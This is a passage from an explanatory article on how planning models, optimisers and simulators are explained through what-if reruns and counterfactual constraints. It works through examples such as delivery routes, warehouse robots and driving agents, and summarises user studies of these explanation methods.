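# Explaining a planning model by what-if reruns, and why the answers depend on the model's own assumptions

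## What a planning model is and what a what-if rerun does

A planning model describes a task so that a computer system can work out what to do. It contains the possible states, the available actions, the effects of each action, and an objective that defines a good result. A planner is a procedure that searches the model for a good course of action. People who must approve or carry out the system's recommendation often want to know the reason for it. One way to explain it is a what-if rerun, in which someone changes one thing, usually the action, runs the planner or its model again, and compares the new result with the original.

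### Models and planners

In the simplest planning models, a state is just a list of facts. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, set out the usual form, known as STRIPS. A task has four parts: a set of facts that can be true or false ("the van is at the depot"), a set of actions, a starting state, and a goal, meaning the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, a cost, a list ADD of facts that it makes true and a list DEL of facts that it makes false. Taking action a in state s leads to the state

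γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

which is the old state without the facts in DEL and with the facts in ADD. Driving from the depot to a customer deletes "the van is at the depot" and adds "the van is at the customer". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is one that no other plan beats on cost.

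The model does not tell the planner how to search. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) traces this separation between model and search to a maxim of the planning researcher McDermott, that models should contain "axioms, not advice". Someone who knows the delivery business can therefore read or change the model without knowing how the planner works. What-if reruns depend on this separation because they change the task but not the search procedure.

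Planning systems come in several kinds. A symbolic planner searches a model made of facts and actions, like the one above, for a sequence that reaches the goal. An optimiser picks values for a set of decision variables so as to make an objective as small or as large as possible within given constraints; Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, write the linear case as minimising cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where x holds the decisions, c their costs, and A and b the limits on them. A simulator is a model of a system that people can run forward and experiment on in place of the system itself. A learned world model also predicts what each action leads to, but it gets its predictions from data, where the other kinds usually rely on equations or rules that someone wrote by hand. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, expresses the central piece as

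s′ ~ p(· | s, a),

so that the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution that depends on the present state and the action.

Simulators and world models only predict, so they need a search procedure before they can recommend anything. Other systems act without an explicit prediction, using what Zhu calls a policy, which maps what the system has observed to an action. A policy alone can choose the left turn without estimating where the right turn would have led, and then there is no prediction to rerun. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats dependence on the action as one of the features that distinguish a world model from other predictive models, because it lets users ask what would have happened after the other turn.

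### Why A rather than B?

Suppose a delivery firm can reach a customer by two roads. Its planning model, fitted to past trips, gives travel times of 42.4 minutes for the North road and 57.6 minutes for the South road. The objective is to arrive as early as possible, so the planner recommends North. The dispatcher, who would have sent the van South, asks why.

Philosophers and psychologists have studied questions like hers for decades. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews that research and finds wide agreement that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. People mostly ask why when an event surprises them, and the foil is then what they expected. The dispatcher's foil is the South road.

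To answer her, the system reruns the model with South forced in place of the planner's choice. The rerun returns 57.6 minutes. The contrast, or difference between the predicted outcomes of the recommendation and the foil, is 57.6 − 42.4 = 15.2 minutes. According to the model, the South road would take 15.2 minutes longer.

With two roads and one trip, the comparison is a subtraction. In a plan with many steps, the forced action can change everything after it. Fox and colleagues therefore propose following the original plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserting the user's action, planning onwards from the resulting state, and comparing the total costs of the two plans.

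Users often leave out the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which could mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut. It is useless if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain both choices equally well. A dispatcher who asks only "Why North?" may have South in mind, or a later departure, or another van. Each alternative needs a different rerun, and if the system assumes the wrong one, it will return a correct number that doesn't answer the dispatcher's question.

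Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, think that not every why-question has a foil. Some questions, in their view, come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and these call for an unbroken chain of causes. Such questions arise in planning too. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand would be too high during the evening peak to reconfigure anything. An engineer puzzled by the early switch may only want to know which later step it makes possible, and can find that in the model's record of preconditions and effects without a rerun.

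Where there is a foil, though, comparing the two cases is usually more useful than describing each of them. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller complains that many explanation systems accept a contrastive question and then give complete explanations of both the fact and the foil, leaving the user to find the difference. A rerun shows a difference, but only in the predicted outcome. The dispatcher learns that South is 15.2 minutes slower, but not why. To find out, someone has to change other parts of the model.

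### What a rerun can change

The action is one of several things that a rerun can alter. Each change answers its own question.

| What changes | Question it answers | In the two-road example |
|---|---|---|
| The action | What does the model predict if we do B? | Force the South road |
| The starting state | Would the advice be the same from a different situation? | Start the van from another depot |
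| The goal or objective | Does the advice depend on what we asked for? | Minimise fuel in place of minutes |
| The effects or costs of actions | Which of the model's estimates does the advice rest on? | Lower the South road's time until the planner switches |

The last row shows the dispatcher when the recommendation would change, which the forced action did not. The planner will switch to South once the model's estimate for that road falls below 42.4 minutes, so the recommendation holds for any error in the South estimate smaller than 15.2 minutes, provided the North estimate is right.

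Pozanco and colleagues sort the planning literature by which part of the task researchers change, and illustrate each change with a truck that must deliver two packages across a small road network. Adding a second truck would save trips back and forth, and adding a direct road to one of the destinations would shorten the route. If the truck has burned more fuel than expected, the goal might change to delivering only one package, or to dropping both at a point partway. Their example for the starting state is a truck stuck at an isolated location. A planner that has worked out in advance how much a link to the rest of the network would be worth can monitor whether one opens. Explanation is only one use for such changes, and much of the work they survey aims to make an impossible task possible or to find a lower-cost plan. One line of this work, model reconciliation, is close to the dispatcher's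 concern. Researchers look for changes to the actions, or only to their costs, that would make a given plan optimal. Applied to her plan, this would show what would have to be true for the South road to be the right choice.

Chen and colleagues' OptiChat makes a similar distinction in its own terms. In this system, a language model turns a user's question into a change to an optimisation model, and a solver works out the result. A "why-not" question restricts the decision. One example asks why the model does not recommend building a steam boiler or a furnace. OptiChat adds the constraint that the plan must include at least one of them and solves again, and the lowest possible cost rises from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. A "what-if" question changes the data without restricting the decision. In one example, the plant can still meet demand if regulators cut the carbon dioxide limit by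 10%, but at a lower profit.

Users may also want to change the rules of the problem. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes another language-model tool for optimisation, gives the examples of capping each supplier's share of purchases at 40% and replacing an overtime limit with a penalty in the objective. Both changes alter which plans count as acceptable or good, so they belong with the goal in the table.

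Small changes to the data sometimes don't require rerunning the optimiser. In a linear model without whole-number decisions, the solver's output includes the rate at which the best objective value changes with each limit. OptiChat uses these rates to answer questions about small fluctuations, such as how much profit is lost for each order that customers withdraw. The rates hold only near the original values, so for a large change, such as the loss of a third of all orders, Chen and colleagues solve the altered model again.

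A rerun also produces a complete new plan. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) states explicitly that this plan exists only for comparison with the one in force, so it is not new advice. The comparison shows the effect of one change because everything else stays the same. If the dispatcher forces the South road and moves the depot in the same run, she cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the road.

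### Two other uses of "counterfactual"

Researchers often call a what-if rerun a counterfactual, a word that they also use for two other things.

Counterfactual simulatability is one test of explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a person who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions. If a language model states that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. Readers could infer that it would also call pork belly hard to find, but it did not. Across a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions from the explanations matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

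In such a test the person predicts the result, whereas in a rerun the model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use the test in *Would this change your answer?* to compare tools for looking inside language models. They point out that anyone with access to the model could run the changed input, and they do this themselves to get the right answers. In one case the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters.

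The test still matters to anyone who offers explanations, because an explanation can make people feel informed without helping them predict what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people guess a language model's answers with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Those explanations were prose written by the model, and a number from a rerun may help more or less.

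The other is the "counterfactual explanation" of machine learning, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their standard example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 the bank's system would have approved it. Such an explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. To find it, a program looks for an input x′ that produces the desired output and lies as close as possible to the real input x, with distance

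d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ measures how widely feature k varies in the data. A rerun works in the opposite direction. The dispatcher names the change and the model computes the outcome, while Wachter and colleagues name the outcome and search for the change. The nearest thing to their method in the table above is lowering the South road's time until the planner switches.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what change would have given one slightly above-average student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the smallest change lowered the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and left the entrance test score almost the same. With the weighted distance above, it lowered the test score from 39 to 34 and left the grade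 average unchanged. A what-if rerun doesn't need a distance measure, because the user has already picked the alternative.

Explanations by rerun and by input change do share a limit, which Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. Their statements describe what the system has learned, which "need not reflect reality", and they don't account for what causes what. For example, their method can show that a network that predicts diabetes would have given a patient a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin reading had been different. A doctor can't conclude from this that changing the patient's insulin would change her risk, and Wachter and colleagues accept that experts choosing a treatment may need an accurate causal model.

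A planning model seems better placed because it exists to predict what actions lead to, but its predictions can be wrong. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, treat gaps between a system's world model and reality as needing their own explanation, separate from that of the decision. For robots, the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a plausible predicted future does not show that the model responds correctly to a change of action. In the delivery case, 15.2 minutes is exactly the difference between two numbers in the model. The dispatcher will probably take it to mean that a van sent South this morning would arrive 15.2 minutes later than one sent North, which may not be true of the actual roads.

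## Reruns that plan again under the user's constraint

When a user objects to one step of a longer plan, the planner has to rework the other steps to fit the user's choice. What the user learns depends on how the system passes that choice to the planner and on how good the second plan is.

### Injecting an action and replanning

Fox and colleagues' procedure inserts the user's action into the original plan and replans from there, but it does not make the planner follow the suggestion through. Suppose the dispatcher can force only the first stretch of her route, a five-minute drive to the turn-off for the South road. The van could then continue south, or it could drive back and take the North road, for a total of 5 + 5 + 42.4 = 52.4 minutes. If the whole southern route takes 57.6 minutes, the planner will turn the van round. The dispatcher then learns that the detour adds ten minutes, but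 she learns nothing about the South road.

One remedy is to forbid the planner to return to the state where the user stepped in. Fox and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the new plan can still rejoin the old one a few steps later. They end up with four possible results. The planner may undo the user's action at once and continue as before. It may rejoin the original plan after k more steps, and then the system can compare the costs of the two stretches,

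C_A = c(A) + c(α₁) + … + c(αₖ) and C_B = c(B) + c(β₁) + … + c(βₖ),

where A is the planner's action, B is the user's, and the α and β steps are what follows each of them. The rest of the plan is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The planner may also find a plan that leads to a different goal, or it may find no plan at all.

Getting a useful answer can take several reruns, as an example with two planetary rovers shows. The rovers must send back rock data, soil data and a photograph. The planner's solution takes 53.003 time units and uses Rover0 to collect the rock sample. A user asks why Rover1 didn't do that, so Fox and colleagues remove Rover0's sampling action from the model and plan again. In the new plan, Rover1 does everything, and it takes 63.006 units. The user might then ask why Rover0 stands idle. If the user requires at least one action by Rover0, the planner has it drive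 to the rock site and do nothing there. If the user requires Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner finds no plan.

The rock sample was the only job Rover0 could do, because Rover0 cannot reach the soil and only Rover1 has a camera suited to the photograph. The reruns pointed towards this explanation, but Fox and colleagues found it in the problem description.

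### Turning the question into a constraint

Fox and colleagues edited the model by hand to answer the question about the idle rover. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, automate such edits. Their system turns the user's question about a plan into a constraint φ that the new plan must meet, and builds it into the planning model Π to produce a restricted model, Π × φ. The original planner solves the restricted model, a separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and the user sees both plans side by side.

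The edits use only ordinary facts and goals, so a planner that works on the original model will usually work on the restricted one. To force an action into the plan, the system adds a new fact that only this action makes true, and includes that fact in the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. Similar edits can fix the order of two actions or confine an action to a period of time.

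Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with a small warehouse. Six shelves stand in a ring, and two robots, Tom and Jerry, must bring pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. One of the robots must set up a shelf before either can unload a pallet there, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. In the planner's solution, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves to shelf 2. Jerry carries pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20.003 minutes.

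Tom reaches shelf 6, where pallet 2 is, after three minutes. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The system adds "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6" to the goal and plans again. In the new plan, Tom still sets up both shelves first. He then returns to shelf 6 for the pallet and takes it to shelf 1, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 until shelf 6 is free. This plan takes 23.502 minutes, so the contrast with the original plan is 3.499 minutes.

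Another user might wonder why Tom drives on to shelf 2 after finishing his work. When that move is forbidden, the planner returns the same 23.502-minute plan. Without the move, Tom would still be at shelf 1 when Jerry arrived with the pallet. In this case, a user can work out the purpose of the move by comparing the two plans.

The answer also depends on when the action has to happen. Krarup and colleagues offer a version of the first question that follows Fox and colleagues' procedure. Tom must load pallet 2 at the moment when he would have set up shelf 6, and everything before that stays the same. No plan can then complete the task. Jerry has already picked up pallet 1, so both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up. "It would make the task impossible" and "it would take 3.5 minutes longer" are both correct answers to why Tom doesn't load the pallet.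 They differ because only the second comes from a rerun that lets the planner revise the early steps.

Forced actions can be as pointless here as they were for Rover0. If the user insists that Tom set up shelf 4, which nobody needs, the planner adds a short stop and returns a plan of 23.004 minutes. Krarup and colleagues therefore tried a stricter edit, which traces the effects of the forced action and requires those effects to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4, pick it up again and carry it to shelf 6, in a plan of 29.003 minutes. This plan technically uses the shelf, but only by adding needless steps. To rule out such steps completely, the system would probably have to search through many sets of actions that the plan could do without.

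Users can keep adding constraints, each time to the original model or to any of the restricted ones. In principle, they can steer the planner to any valid plan this way. But their questions must use the model's vocabulary. A user who thinks pallet 1 took too long to arrive cannot say so directly, because the model has no term for the time between two actions. The user has to approach the issue through several narrower questions.

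### What a cheaper or dearer plan proves

A restriction only removes plans, so every plan for the restricted model is also valid for the original. This determines what the comparison can prove.

Suppose the planner's first plan costs C and its plan under the constraint costs C_φ. If C_φ is lower than C, the first plan was not optimal, because the planner could have returned the second plan to begin with. This conclusion doesn't depend on how good the planner is, since anyone can check that the second plan is valid and add up its cost.

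Even if C_φ is higher than C, the user's idea may still be better, because the planner may have missed a cheaper plan that respects the constraint. To show that the foil is worse, the system needs a lower bound on the cost of every plan that contains it. An optimal planner provides one, and so does a planner that guarantees a cost of at most w times the lowest possible, because no plan under the constraint can then cost less than C_φ / w. In the warehouse, a guarantee of 10% (w = 1.1) would be enough, since 23.502 / 1.1 = 21.365 is still above C = 20.003, but a guarantee of 20% would not, since 23.502 / 1.2 = 19.585.

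The size of the contrast is also uncertain. Let c* be the lowest possible cost in the original model and c*_φ the lowest possible cost under the constraint. Then

C_φ − C = (c*_φ − c*) + [(C_φ − c*_φ) − (C − c*)].

The first term is how much worse the user's constraint makes the best possible plan within the model. The term in square brackets is the difference between the planner's two shortfalls, which have nothing to do with the user's suggestion. Krarup and colleagues state that 20.003 minutes is optimal for the warehouse, so having Tom load the pallet cannot make the plan faster. The second plan has no such guarantee, so 3.499 minutes is only the most time the constraint could add.

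These shortfalls can be large. Krarup and colleagues ran 840 reruns on 12 benchmark problems, using questions that a program had picked largely at random. Their planner, POPF, returns the best plan it can find in the time allowed. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement shortened a plan of length 256.171 by 84.83, or about a third. A constraint can help by removing parts of the search where the planner would have wasted time.

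At the other extreme, one constraint added 2,541 to a plan of 2,880. Krarup and colleagues suspect that isolated jumps like this may come from inefficient solutions, so a user who saw that figure might be wrong to conclude that her suggestion was terrible. A single rerun can't show whether that happened here, but a longer search could.

The same caution applies when the planner finds no plan. This happened in 86 of the 840 reruns, within a time limit that was three minutes for most problems, and the planner did not prove that any of the 86 was impossible. In the smallest problem about a space station crew, it failed on all ten questions that forbade an action. The original plan had only 12 actions, so some of them may have been indispensable, but Krarup and colleagues could not establish this. Proof that no such plan exists would be an explanation, but a failure to find one in three minutes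 mostly reflects the planner's limits. In the warehouse, by contrast, it is easy to see why two robots with full hands are stuck.

Users may also care about a measure that the planner was not set to minimise. Fox and colleagues propose scoring both plans on the user's own measure, such as total cost instead of duration. The scores will be right, but if the planner was set to minimise duration both times, both plans may be far from the cheapest.

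### Two studies with users

All of this is useful only if people ask questions of the form "why A rather than B?" about plans. In their first study, Krarup and colleagues described three tasks in detail to 15 people with no background in planning, and showed them an animation of a plan for each task. In the first task a family crossed a river by boat, in the second trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question they had.

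Participants asked 157 why-questions, 6 what-questions and 5 how-questions, 168 in total. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of these, or 89.9%, as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. They had told participants to ask only about such decisions for the second and third animations, which must have raised the share. But they gave no such instruction for the first animation, and 65 of its 67 questions were why-questions.

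The figure of 90% depends more on how the researchers interpreted the questions. In the largest group, made up of 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included a certain action. When they named no alternative, Krarup and colleagues assumed the alternative was to leave the action out. Participants named another action they had expected in its place in only 35 questions. The study therefore supports the view that people want to know the reasons for particular choices. It is weaker evidence that they usually have a specific alternative in mind, which the system needs to run the right comparison.

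The second study tested the system itself. Twenty volunteers, most of them engineers, software developers, students or academics, used it to understand the 20.003-minute warehouse plan. Ten saw the original plan and the new one with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same plans without colours or highlighting. Both groups could ask as many questions as they liked. The group with highlighting asked 5.1 on average and spent 24.2 minutes on the task, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the group without it.

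Afterwards they rated statements about the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 ("somewhat agree") in the first group and 3 ("neutral") in the second. Krarup and colleagues report a significant difference, with p around 0.0000001. A value that small is hard to get from 20 people, which suggests that the test treated each person's answers to different statements as independent. That would exaggerate the certainty of the result.

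Both groups had reruns, so the study can't show whether reruns are better than no reruns. It shows that people like to see the differences marked. It measured participants' satisfaction but not their understanding, and Hong and Roth found that the two don't always go together for explanations written by language models. Some participants could see how the plan had changed but noticed that something was missing. One wanted the "logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted the answer as a sentence.

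### Changing and re-solving an optimisation model

Researchers at Microsoft built an earlier system of the same kind as OptiChat, called OptiGuide, in 2023. In both, a language model changes an optimisation model and a solver works out the result. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, explain OptiGuide with a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries and sells the coffee in three shops. The optimiser chooses how much to buy from each supplier s for each roastery r, written xₛᵣ, and how much to send from each roastery to each shop, to meet demand at the lowest total cost.

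A manager asks OptiGuide what would happen if the company stopped shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. OptiGuide puts the question in a prompt with sample questions and the code that answers them. The language model writes code that adds a constraint setting that shipment to zero, in effect x₁₂ = 0. Another component checks the code and, if it fails, sends it back for correction or reports an error. The solver then works out a new plan, and the language model describes the result alongside the original cost. The company's data stay in the solver and the database, so the language model's provider never receives them.

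This is model restriction again. If supplier 3 can provide only half its usual quantity, every plan that remains possible was possible before, so the lowest cost cannot fall. If the user instead asks about a new price for supplier 3's beans, the same plans are available but their costs have changed, so a lower total would not show that the first plan was a mistake. Optimisers have an advantage over a planner like POPF because, for problems of this kind, they normally keep track of a lower limit on the cost as they search. Someone needs that limit to show that the user's alternative really is worse.

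Translation is now the weak point. With GPT-4, OptiGuide averaged 93% accuracy across five test scenarios. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, a later account of the version that Microsoft uses to plan server deliveries to its data centres, reports around 90%, also with GPT-4. Some test questions had bad grammar or were unusual for the field. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes.

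If the code doesn't run, the system can detect this and try again. Code that runs but answers a different question is much harder to catch, because the solver still returns a plausible number. One of Li and colleagues' sample questions is "Can I use roasting facility 1 only for retail location 2?" This could mean that the roastery should supply no other shop, or that the shop should buy from no other roastery. In the company's optimal plan, roastery 1 supplies all of shop 2's coffee and also supplies shops 1 and 3. The first reading therefore requires a new plan, while the second changes nothing and adds no cost. A manager who meant the first but got the answer to the second would wrongly believe that the restriction added no cost.

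Krarup and colleagues avoid this problem by having users build their questions from a menu of types and actions. Users give up some freedom but know which constraint the planner will receive. Microsoft's system also limited the range of questions, supporting only the most common what-if questions at the time of the later account. That account also distinguishes between changing an existing model and writing a new one from a description. Language models could write new models for simple supply chains but not reliably for complex industrial ones, and there were no adequate tools for checking the result. A what-if rerun is easier for the language model because most of the planning model already exists and has been in use.

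### Asking for the smallest change to the problem

A user who knows what kind of plan she wants may ask what prevents it. A dispatcher, for example, might ask what would have to change for the van to be back at the depot by the end of every trip. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) answer such questions by looking for the smallest change to a planning problem P that produces plans with a property ψ the user wants. Like the loan explanations of Wachter and colleagues, this method starts from the desired result and searches for the change.

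Their example has a driver, a truck and three places: a depot, a butcher's and a coffee shop. The truck, the meat and the coffee are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk anywhere. No plan can make the deliveries, so the user has no plan to dispute or rerun. The useful answer is a change to the problem that makes the deliveries possible, such as starting the driver at the depot.

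The user can describe the wanted property in a logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which apply to the sequence of states that a plan passes through. Gigante and colleagues distinguish two versions of the question. In the existential version, the changed problem must have at least one plan with the property. For example, if the user wants the option of visiting the coffee shop before the butcher's, but no road leads from the first to the second, relaxing the conditions for driving would let the truck make that trip. In the universal version, the changed problem must have at least one plan, and all its plans must have the property. If the truck should always end up back at the depot, adding this to the goal ensures it.

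Such changes can add plans as well as remove them, so a better plan for the changed problem doesn't show that the original plan was poor. The user learns about the problem instead. In the rover example, the reruns showed that Rover0 had nothing else to do, but Fox and colleagues had to read the model to find out why. A search for the smallest change that would give Rover0 another job might have led them to the missing route to the soil.

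"Smallest" needs a definition here too. For the starting state, Gigante and colleagues count the facts that change. Moving the driver from the coffee shop to the depot takes two changes, because one fact becomes false and another becomes true. Leaving him at the coffee shop and declaring that he is also at the depot takes only one. Users therefore have to add conditions that exclude impossible situations, and Gigante and colleagues show that these conditions can go into the same formula as the wanted property. For goals, they count the end states that the change adds or removes, so a short addition such as "and the truck is at the depot" can count as a very large change.

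Most of the paper is about how hard these searches are. Gigante and colleagues consider changes to the starting state, the goal and the conditions for actions, each in the existential and the universal version. In five of these six cases, deciding whether a change of a given size is enough is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution. A computer can solve problems in this class with a moderate amount of memory, but possibly not in a reasonable time. For example, their procedure for the starting state tests every alternative within the allowed number of changes, which needs little memory but can take exponentially many tests. For the sixth case, in which the conditions for actions change and every plan must have the property, Gigante and colleagues prove only a higher upper limit on the difficulty.

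## Reruns that simulate what follows from another action

Many systems that drive cars or control robots use a policy to choose one action at a time, so they have no finished plan that a user could compare with another. A simulator or a learned world model can predict where each action leads. A user who wonders why the system did A and not B can force B once in the model, let a policy choose the actions after that, and see what happens. Researchers call such a simulated sequence of states and actions a rollout.

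### The forced action, the horizon and the policy

The rerun starts from the state s₀ in which the system chose A. The first step uses the user's action, and the policy π chooses every later one:

s₁ ~ p(· | s₀, B), then aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ) for t = 1, …, k − 1.

The number of steps, k, is the horizon. A second rollout of the same length starts from s₀ with A. Users can watch the two rollouts side by side. They can also add up each rollout's rewards, the scores the objective gives to each step, and subtract one total from the other. If the model involves chance, one pair of rollouts can mislead, so users need many pairs.

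Krarup and colleagues' replanning system looks for a good plan that includes B, whereas a rollout shows what one particular policy π would do after B, whether or not those actions are good. The rollout's result depends on both k and π, and the question "why not B?" doesn't specify either.

The two delivery roads show how much this matters. Suppose both are 40 km long and traffic on the North road moves at a steady speed. On the South road, the van covers the first 15 km in ten minutes on a dual carriageway, then slows to about 32 km/h through villages. The total times are still 42.4 minutes for the North road and 57.6 minutes for the South road. The dispatcher forces her van onto the South road for the first five minutes, and the table compares it with a van that goes North from the start.

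| Policy after the forced stretch | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the South road | 5.6 km ahead | 7.0 km behind | 15.2 minutes later |
| Take the fastest route from wherever the van is | 9.4 km behind | 9.4 km behind | 10 minutes later |

All six answers are correct for this model. If the van stays on the South road and the simulation stops after ten minutes, South looks like the better choice, and it stays ahead until about the 23rd minute. Running the simulation for longer corrects this, but it also lets later decisions affect the result more. In the second row, the van turns round after five minutes, making the same ten-minute detour as before, so only the first row answers the dispatcher's question.

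Some systems can estimate what happens after the rollout stops. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often have a learned value function V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. Adding V(sₖ) to the rewards of the first k steps reduces the error from stopping early, but this part of the answer is then the agent's own estimate. Many agents also estimate the whole sum directly, as

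Q(s₀, B) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Such a Q-value already assumes that the agent follows its own policy after B. A rollout adds the events behind the number.

### Two futures side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents the rollout as a short video. The method, COViz, explains an agent that drives a simulated car on a motorway and can speed up, slow down, move one lane left or right, or do nothing. At each moment of a drive, the program saves the current state, forces the agent's second-choice action, and lets the agent's policy continue until it has seven new states. It then reloads the saved state and continues with the agent's preferred action. In the video, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone after the second-choice action.

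Amitai and colleagues chose seven steps to suit the motorway. Fewer steps would not have given the two paths time to separate, and more would have made the video reflect later situations as much as the one in question. Because the reruns used the agent's own policy, the agent could undo the forced action, as in the example of the van that turns round. The researchers first tried showing moments where the agent's Q-values for the two actions differed most, but the large difference led the agent to undo the forced action, so the two paths were almost identical.

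Amitai and colleagues therefore picked the moments with the largest difference in estimated value between the two final states, |V(sₖ with A) − V(sₖ with B)|. Something happens in the resulting videos, but users see the moments when a deviation mattered most, which may not be typical. They suggest that future work force a sequence of actions, which would also suit the dispatcher.

To test the videos, they trained three agents that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four situations for each agent and judged which of two goals it weighted more heavily. In the first study, with 115 people in the analysis, those who saw only clips of the agent's actual driving got 31% of the comparisons right. Those who saw the COViz videos got 42%, those who saw bar charts splitting the agent's expected reward by goal got 45%, and those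 who saw both the videos and the charts got 64%. In the second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation and scored 40% with the videos, 48% with the charts and 63% with both.

Combining videos and charts gave a significant gain in both studies, but the difference between videos alone and charts alone was not significant in either. Amitai and colleagues describe each method on its own as better than random, but neither reached 50%, the score guessing would give if every question offered just two answers. A video shows that the car would have ended up behind a lorry, but not whether the agent avoided this because of the lower speed or the lane. The charts can show which it was. In the second study, however, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos first, and 26 ranked the combination last.

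### A language model that queries a simulator

COViz picks the alternative action by a fixed rule. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to choose the reruns. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of a simulated car among other vehicles. The language model can send the simulator four kinds of query.

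| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Puts in a new vehicle with a given start and destination | A car at one position heading for another |
| REMOVE | Takes a vehicle out from the beginning | Run the scene without vehicle 1 |
| WHATIF | Forces a vehicle to carry out given manoeuvres from a given time | Vehicle 1 turns at step 40 |
| WHAT | Looks up a vehicle's state and action at a given time | What vehicle 1 was doing at step 40 |

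WHATIF forces an action, as an ordinary rollout does, but the language model can apply it to any vehicle, not only the one it is explaining. ADD and REMOVE change the starting state. WHAT changes nothing, although the simulator may have to keep running to reach the requested time.

The loop begins when a user asks something like "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" AXIS turns the recorded drive into text, including positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "change lanes", and gives it with the question to the language model, which writes one query. The simulator goes back or forward to the right moment, overrides the vehicles' normal behaviour as the query requires, and runs until the scene ends. AXIS converts the new drive into text along with its rewards, such as the time taken to reach the destination, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. It can then send another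 query, for up to ten rounds, or write DONE to stop. Finally, it writes an explanation based on everything it has collected.

In the lane-change example, vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, reported that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 was absent or kept from merging. DeepSeek-V3 reported that vehicle 0 had to slow down sharply when it was forced to stay in its lane. Together, these reruns show that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 was merging, and that changing lanes let it avoid slowing sharply. Forcing a single action would not show both.

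Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. Five scenarios had normal traffic, two had another driver behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. As a baseline, the same language models explained the same drives without the simulator. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5, and no people rated the explanations. Claude scored how satisfying each explanation seemed, compared it with an expert's account for correctness, and then used it to pick the car's destination and next action from four options. The results below compare the baseline with AXIS. (The paper's description of the experiment lists o1 where its results have o4-mini.)

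| Language model | Preference, 1–5 | Correctness, 1–5 | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
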